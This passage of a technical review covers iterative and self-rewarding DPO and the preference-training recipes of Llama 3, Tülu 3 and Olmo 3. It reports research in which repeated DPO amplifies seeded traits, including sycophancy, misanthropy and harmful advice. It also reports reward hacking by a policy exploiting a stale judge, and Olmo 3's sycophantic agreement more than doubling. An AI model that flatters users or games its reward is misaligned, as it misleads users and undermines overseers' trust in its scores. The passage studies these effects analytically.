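Wolf and colleagues trained only with PPO, so we can only partly infer whether their recommendations apply to DPO. Iterative DPO has the same problem whenever a reward model labels its pairs, because a reward model trained before the first round scores responses that are increasingly unlike its training data. Tang and colleagues also saw policies trained with the IPO loss improve and then get worse as they moved away from the base model. Retraining the reward model on labelled responses from the latest policy should help iterative DPO too, but it requires new outside labels, which many DPO loops are designed to avoid.

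The result on pooling is less certain to transfer to DPO. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, old pairs train only the reward model. In DPO, they can also train the policy directly, and some of them compare responses that the policy no longer generates.

Wolf and colleagues also consider whether such a loop must converge. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses leaves it unchanged. One theorem guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. They doubt that PPO satisfies this condition. The exact target with a fixed reference comes closer to satisfying it when β is large, because changing a score difference by δ changes the corresponding log ratio by δ/β.

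### When a seeded trait grows

Repeated training can strengthen a trait even when the labeller doesn't favour it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. The traits included superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), sycophancy, misanthropy and a tendency to give harmful advice ("misalignment"). "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

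The DPO experiments began by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs, with chosen responses that showed the trait and rejected ones from the initial model. In each later cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones still came from the initial model. Nobody judged the quality of the responses, so the setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, using 12 questions per trait.

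| Training | Start of each cycle | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat responses | Initial model | Usually persisted or faded |
| Supervised, on documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Supervised, on documents | Latest model | No significant growth |
| DPO | Latest model | Strong growth for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly no growth |

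For supervised training, Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes. In one setting, the trait "lucky" grew from 24 seed examples but faded almost to nothing from 26. When they repeated cases of growth with new random seeds, growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs that kept the seeded model and in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained it. With enough data, a trait could persist for 20 cycles without growing.

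Growth under continued DPO was much more reliable. For lucky, it appeared in every run with 80, 120 or 160 pairs per cycle, at values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. It also appeared when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back instead of from the initial model.

The DPO formula explains why. Let L be the log of a response's probability under the latest model divided by its probability under the initial model. If a pair contains one response from each model, the chance that a given response is the chosen one is σ of the difference in L. The labels therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with L as the score. If the latest model is also the reference, as it was in the continued runs, an exact round gives

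L_{k+1} = (1 + 1/β) · L_k

up to a constant for each prompt. At β = 0.1, every difference between the model and its starting point grows by a factor of 11 per round. The labels contain no judgement about the trait, but the trait helps to identify which model wrote the response, and DPO strengthens whatever does so.

Restarting from the initial model, with that model as the reference, only reduces the factor from 1 + 1/β to 1/β. Exact rounds would still amplify the trait by a factor of 10. This probably didn't happen in the experiments because each cycle trained for only one short pass over a few dozen to 160 pairs. A restarted model had to make its entire change from the initial model in that pass, while a continued model built on the changes from earlier cycles.

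One exception supports this explanation. Restarted models did show some growth with 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, though it stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles built on consecutive models, which seems sensible, but the formula suggests that restarting protects less when each round trains for longer.

Most lucky runs stayed coherent as the trait grew, according to the judge, although in a representative DPO run the sentences became very short by the fourth cycle. The average number of plausible next tokens rose along with the trait, then dropped sharply in the three runs that lost coherence, all of which combined a small β with 120 or 160 pairs. A developer who watched only for entropy collapse could therefore miss a growing trait.

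These DPO results come from one small model, and real users would not always prefer the newest response. They might start rejecting the model's advice long before it was full of golden threads and destiny. Sycophancy is more worrying, as Roe and colleagues argue, because users may keep rewarding it.

### Models that judge their own responses

In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes responses and judges their quality, so each round of training can change how it does both. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B in three iterations, the first with supervised fine-tuning and the other two with DPO. In each DPO round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, scored them by following a judging prompt, and trained on pairs formed from its scores. It improved at both following instructions and judging responses. The final model outperformed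 Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same loop to individual steps of reasoning.

Self-labelling can work when judging is easier than writing, as in Swamy and colleagues' explanation of online DPO's advantage. Model size also seems to matter. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on three sizes of Llama. By each model's best round, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 20.0% to 35.6% at 70 billion parameters, from 8.7% to 19.9% at 8 billion, and only from 3.0% to 3.4% at 3 billion.

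DICE, another method from 2024, replaces the judging prompt with the policy's implicit reward. It starts with a policy trained by an ordinary round of DPO, then uses that policy's own log ratios to choose which of its new responses to label as preferred. This makes it easy to calculate how an error propagates.

Suppose people like A and B equally, but noise in the first round leaves B with an implicit reward 0.2 higher. Later rounds label pairs with the implicit reward measured against π₀, draw each label with its Bradley–Terry probability, and use the latest policy as the reference. Each exact round then adds the current implicit reward to itself, so the difference doubles:

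| Round | Difference used for labelling | Chance of preferring B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 83% |

A fixed reward model with the same error would prefer B 55% of the time in every round. With a moving reference, the policy's error would still grow, but by 0.2 per round instead of doubling. With the reference fixed at π₀, the self-labelled rounds would train the policy towards what it already is, so the error would not grow and the policy would not improve.

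Exact training on implicit rewards thus adds no information about what people want and can only strengthen preferences the policy already has. In practice it may still help if the first round ended before reaching its target, or if the policy's preferences generalise well to new prompts.

A judging prompt can draw on knowledge that the policy does not use when it writes, so self-judging need not compound the model's errors. The errors can still persist, because the same weights produce the response and the score. A model that has learned a false claim may write it and then reward it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) identifies a different problem, which arises when the judge does not improve with the policy. Its feedback then stops being useful and encourages reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the scoring. Meta-Rewarding, by Wu and colleagues, addresses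 this by having the model also evaluate its own judgements and training on those evaluations. This may improve the judgements, but a learned error can affect the evaluation of a judgement as easily as the judgement itself.

A more direct remedy is to use an outside judge. Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging by Llama 3.1 8B, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better results. Self-judging does, however, avoid the need for a second model.

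### Shrinking contrast between chosen and rejected responses

As a policy improves, its worst responses improve too. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini independently scored the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size over four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

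Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish and causes training to collapse. They prove that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations. The proof gives the claim limited support, because the constant depends on the pair and may be large. It also treats each response as a point in a continuous space. Two paraphrases can have nearly the same meaning and still use different tokens, so their gradients need not be alike.

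Shen and colleagues suspected the opposite, that pairs of similar responses make gradients too large. Neither account is needed to explain slower progress. When two responses are close in quality, the judge mislabels more pairs, and the policy learns less even from correct labels.

Wang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Anchored rejection takes the lowest-scoring response from the current model and the lowest-scoring one from the initial model, and uses whichever scores lower as the rejected response. Future-guided choice trains a temporary model on these pairs and uses that model's best response as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. The current model does all the scoring, and the final training of each round starts from it.

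The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval (AE) and scores on Arena-Hard (AH), both in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Round | Self-rewarding, AE | Self-rewarding, AH | Anchored rejection only, AE | Anchored rejection only, AH | Both parts, AE | Both parts, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 7.7 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 27.9 | 14.6 |
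| 3 | 17.5 | 9.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | | |
| 4 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 13.4 | | |

Ordinary self-rewarding slowed but did not collapse. Its AlpacaEval score was still rising in the fourth round, and its small fall on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. Anchored rejection accounts for 5.8 of the full method's 8.0-point advantage on AlpacaEval. The full method's first-round score is less certain because another table in the same paper lists it as 24.1.

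Two rounds of the full method require four training runs, so Wang and colleagues treat them as using as much compute as four ordinary rounds. They do not count the extra sampling. The full method samples and scores up to 21 responses per prompt in each round, seven from each of three models. If ordinary self-rewarding uses seven per round, two rounds of the full method handle up to 42 responses per prompt, 50% more than the 28 in four ordinary rounds.

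Anchored rejection also resembles the loop in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow. As the policy improves, more of the rejected responses come from the initial model, while the chosen ones come from newer models. Training then reinforces any habit that separates the two, whether or not it makes the answers better. The judge's scores offer some protection, because a habit that lowers them should appear less often among the chosen responses. They don't protect against habits that leave the score unchanged or raise it slightly.

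Length may be one example. The average response on AlpacaEval grew from 1,324 characters to 2,063 after two rounds of the full method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether other habits grew.

### What a guarantee for self-rewarding can cover

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove formal guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They show that a single round can achieve only a limited amount, which depends heavily on the quality of the initial model. The initial model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the error from finite data falls in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. They conclude that self-rewarding can overcome a poor start by moving the model towards internal stability and consistency.

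The reward in their analysis is the model's own log probability for a response, which measures confidence and may not agree with a judge's score. With this reward, the exact update with a moving reference raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then normalises. In the earlier example, the base model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1, one round changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a second raises the probability of A, the response with the lowest score, to 0.94.

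Becoming more consistent therefore helps when the model's most probable answer is usually right. It works much like a majority vote among the model's own answers on mathematics problems that the model mostly solves, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat any common misconception it shares. Fu and colleagues' result can explain why training settles, but concluding that it settles on better answers requires a further assumption linking confidence to quality.

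### Few studies run for more than a handful of rounds

Wang and colleagues report that earlier self-rewarding studies typically ran for two or three rounds, and they extended their baseline to four. Wolf and colleagues also ran four rounds, as did Pang and colleagues on GSM8K, while Tu and colleagues ran six. Most of these studies report smaller gains in the later rounds, but the likely causes differ. Pang and colleagues reused the same prompts, the chosen and rejected responses in Wang and colleagues' pairs became more alike, and Wolf and colleagues restarted from the same base model each round. New prompts might restore progress in Pang and colleagues' setup but do little in Wolf and colleagues'.

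Such short runs also cannot show whether a plateau lasts. A policy might stay level, decline slowly as errors accumulate, or enter a cycle if its preferences are inconsistent. In the earlier calculation, where each round stops short of its target, most of the difference between a moving and a fixed reference appeared after the fifth round, about when these experiments ended.

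## What developers report about preference training in released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta put Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, through six rounds of preference training. The longest of the DPO experiments on reasoning also ran for six rounds, but on a far smaller model. Unlike in most research loops, people compared Llama 3's responses in every round.

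### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta took the idea of rounds from its previous model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it trained five successive versions with human feedback. The first versions relied on rejection sampling, which means generating several responses and fine-tuning on the one that a reward model scores highest. Only later did Meta add PPO. Llama 3 kept the rounds and the rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO. A typical round went like this:

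1. People compare two responses to each prompt, written by two different recent models.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The latest chat model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on these responses and other examples.
5. Meta trains the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

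Because each round of fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, what the model learns in one round reaches the next through the data, not the weights. The effect of selection can still compound. If fine-tuning imitated the selected responses perfectly and the reward model never changed, picking the best of 10 in two successive rounds would have the same effect as picking the best of 100 once. Meta, however, retrained the reward model on new human comparisons. Wolf and colleagues later found that retraining on pooled data reduced overoptimisation.

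Meta used only the newest comparisons for DPO because they better match the policy being trained. These comparisons are still not strictly on-policy, since they come from several models from earlier rounds. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and Meta discarded the pairs in the two weakest of four categories.

Meta trained Llama 3 using DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. It added an NLL term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the desired formatting and keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta suspects this happens because the loss pushes the probability of tokens that appear in both the chosen and rejected responses up and down at the same time. *The Llama 3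 Herd of Models* includes no ablation of these changes, and controlled experiments on the NLL term have had conflicting results. Other developers have adopted the term for single-stage training. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), for example, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers and was trained with an NLL weight of 1.

Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta gives no figures for this comparison.

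Meta had two problems during development that resemble those in self-training experiments. Early rounds of data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta filtered or rebalanced the data. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved greatly when trained on code from a larger model, but the largest model gained nothing from training on its own code and sometimes got worse. Meta solved this by running and testing the code, which gave the model information it did not already have.

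### Tülu 3: one DPO stage

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a single round of preference training when it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models later that year. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and rewards only correct ones.

For most preference pairs, Ai2 sampled responses from four models in a large pool and had GPT-4o rate them. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. Ai2 classes only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) for the 8-billion-parameter model as on-policy. In those pairs, only one of the two responses comes from the model that DPO starts from. Adding such pairs improved the average score over a dataset with responses only from other models.

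Ai2 chose its loss by comparing training runs of an early 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The table shows a selection of these runs. For SimPO and PPO, it shows the better of two runs each.

| Loss | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
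| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Ai2 concluded that length-normalised DPO works best, but its best run with that loss made one pass over the data, while its only run with ordinary DPO made three. With three passes and the same learning rate, the normalised loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7, at most half a point better than ordinary DPO. Reducing the passes from three to one changed the score by 3.9 points. Ai2 also tried six settings of the normalised loss, which gave it more chances to get a high score.

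The normalised loss divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

−log σ( (β/|c|) · log[π(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)] − (β/|d|) · log[π(d|x)/π_ref(d|x)] )

A β of 5 therefore has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.1 on a 50-token response and 0.02 on a 250-token one. For most responses the penalty is weaker than Llama 3's, although the number looks fifty times larger. The target policy changes too. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, it is

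π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · [r(x, y) − b(x)] / β )

where b(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score above b(x) gain probability and the rest lose it, and a long response gains or loses more than a short one with the same score. The normalisation thus does not simply remove the influence of length.

In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and used about 14 times the machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one). Ai2 did not tune the reward model and thinks PPO could do better with more effort, but it chose DPO for preference training and kept PPO mainly for RLVR.

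*Tulu 3* also offers some evidence on reusing prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the existing responses to each prompt did not improve the average score, but adding new prompts did. This fits Pang and colleagues' suspicion that repeated prompts limited their later rounds, although they generated new responses in those rounds.

### Olmo 3: learning from two other models

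Ai2 kept the three stages for its Olmo 3 models but moved even further from on-policy preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. For the Think version, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B writes the chosen response in every pair, the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one, and no judge compares them. Ai2 calls this delta learning, after a 2025 proposal by Geng and colleagues. The idea is that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

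Supervised training on the chosen responses from preference pairs lowered a 7-billion-parameter Think model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2 conjectures that the chosen responses were weaker than the examples it had already used for fine-tuning.

The DPO formula shows how a response can be a poor example to imitate and still be useful in a pair. Let q be the larger model's distribution and s the smaller one's. As in Roe and colleagues' DPO loop, each model always writes the same side of the pair, so log(q/s) acts as the Bradley–Terry score. The target of ordinary DPO is then

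π ∝ π_ref · (q/s)^(1/β)

Supervised training pulls the policy towards q, whereas DPO moves it in the direction from the small model to the large one. Moving in that direction may still improve a policy that has nothing to gain from copying q.

Training therefore reinforces every difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on delta pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

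Delta pairs do not always help. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B changed the average score by between −3.0% and +1.6% across six sets of results. The paper proposes using several models for both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that a policy cannot learn the preference simply by recognising patterns specific to one model.

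### Contrast, dataset size and length

For the Instruct version, Ai2 compared several sources of preference pairs on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous OLMo 2 model | 55.5 |
| Newer response models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
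| Delta pairs alone | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Preference data made with better response models and a better judge did not improve on the older data. Ai2 suspects that nearly all the new responses were good, which left too little contrast between chosen and rejected ones. Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding loop had the same problem as its rejected responses improved, and they also addressed it by bringing back worse ones.

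Ai2 argues that delta pairs and judged pairs provide complementary signals. Combining them raised the average across nine tests by 2.8 points over delta pairs alone, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average of the other eight tests rose by about one point.

As Ai2 added preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. Ai2 therefore tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

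Length remained a problem despite the normalised loss. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such data became much wordier. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. The resulting model scored lower after DPO, especially on mathematics, but higher after reinforcement learning, which was also more stable. Ai2's explanation for the 7-billion-parameter model is that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during that stage.

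### DPO first, online reinforcement learning second

| | Llama 3 | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stages | Six | One | One |
| Source of responses | Recent Llama 3 models | Pool of models, some from the model itself | Qwen3 models, plus a pool for Instruct |
| Labeller | People | GPT-4o | Model size, plus a GPT judge for Instruct |
| Loss | DPO with NLL term | Length-normalised DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
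| Online reinforcement learning afterwards | No | PPO | A variant of GRPO |

Ai2's recipes still sample repeatedly from the latest policy, but they do so in the reinforcement learning stage. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 models show what each stage contributed. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, IFBench tests how well models follow precise instructions, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

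| Model | Test | Fine-tuned | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruct | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning brought the largest gains on mathematics, but it erased everything DPO had added to the Think model's AlpacaEval score. This can't be explained simply by DPO teaching taste and reinforcement learning teaching correctness, because DPO also improved mathematics, and the reinforcement learning stage included chat prompts scored by a model acting as a judge. Ai2 reports that removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage did not cause overoptimisation, although the fall on AlpacaEval suggests that maximising these rewards did some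 harm.

Ai2 also tested whether DPO still helps when reinforcement learning follows it. On the 7-billion-parameter Think model, average scores were 70.1 after fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added instead, and 74.1 with both. The DPO model had lower entropy than the fine-tuned one but solved more AIME problems when allowed up to 32 attempts, so DPO had not removed the variety that reinforcement learning needs. Although these scores come from single runs, they are the best evidence in the three reports that one stage adds to another, because every variant started from the same model.

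The compute needed to generate responses is a practical reason to keep the online stage separate. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, 20 machines generated responses for the 8 that trained the model, and the trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this wait.

Other developers of open reasoning models have skipped some training stages. According to *Olmo 3*, OpenThoughts3 and S1 use only supervised fine-tuning, while SmolLM uses fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

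### Why a successful recipe does not identify the cause

Meta trained Llama 3 with six rounds of DPO on human labels, which shows that the method was workable at 405 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the repetition itself made the model good, because each round also brought new comparisons, new fine-tuning examples, a new reward model and, as the model improved, harder prompts. Meta also averaged the weights of models from different experiments at each stage. To measure the effect of repetition, Meta would have had to train another model in a single round on a comparable amount of data.

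Ai2's success with one stage does not show that further rounds are unnecessary, because Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 learned from stronger models that other developers had already trained. Meta's experience with code suggests that learning from a stronger model matters most for smaller models, since Meta's largest model had no stronger teacher and needed outside feedback instead. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also come from the same developer and share much of their recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

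Some differences between recipes are no larger than the variation between random seeds. When Ai2 fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with three seeds, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Developers also choose settings and checkpoints partly by benchmark score, which favours whichever method they tune most. Meta and Ai2 both release their models' weights, so their reports don't show how developers of closed models divide training between DPO and reinforcement learning, or whether they use DPO at all.
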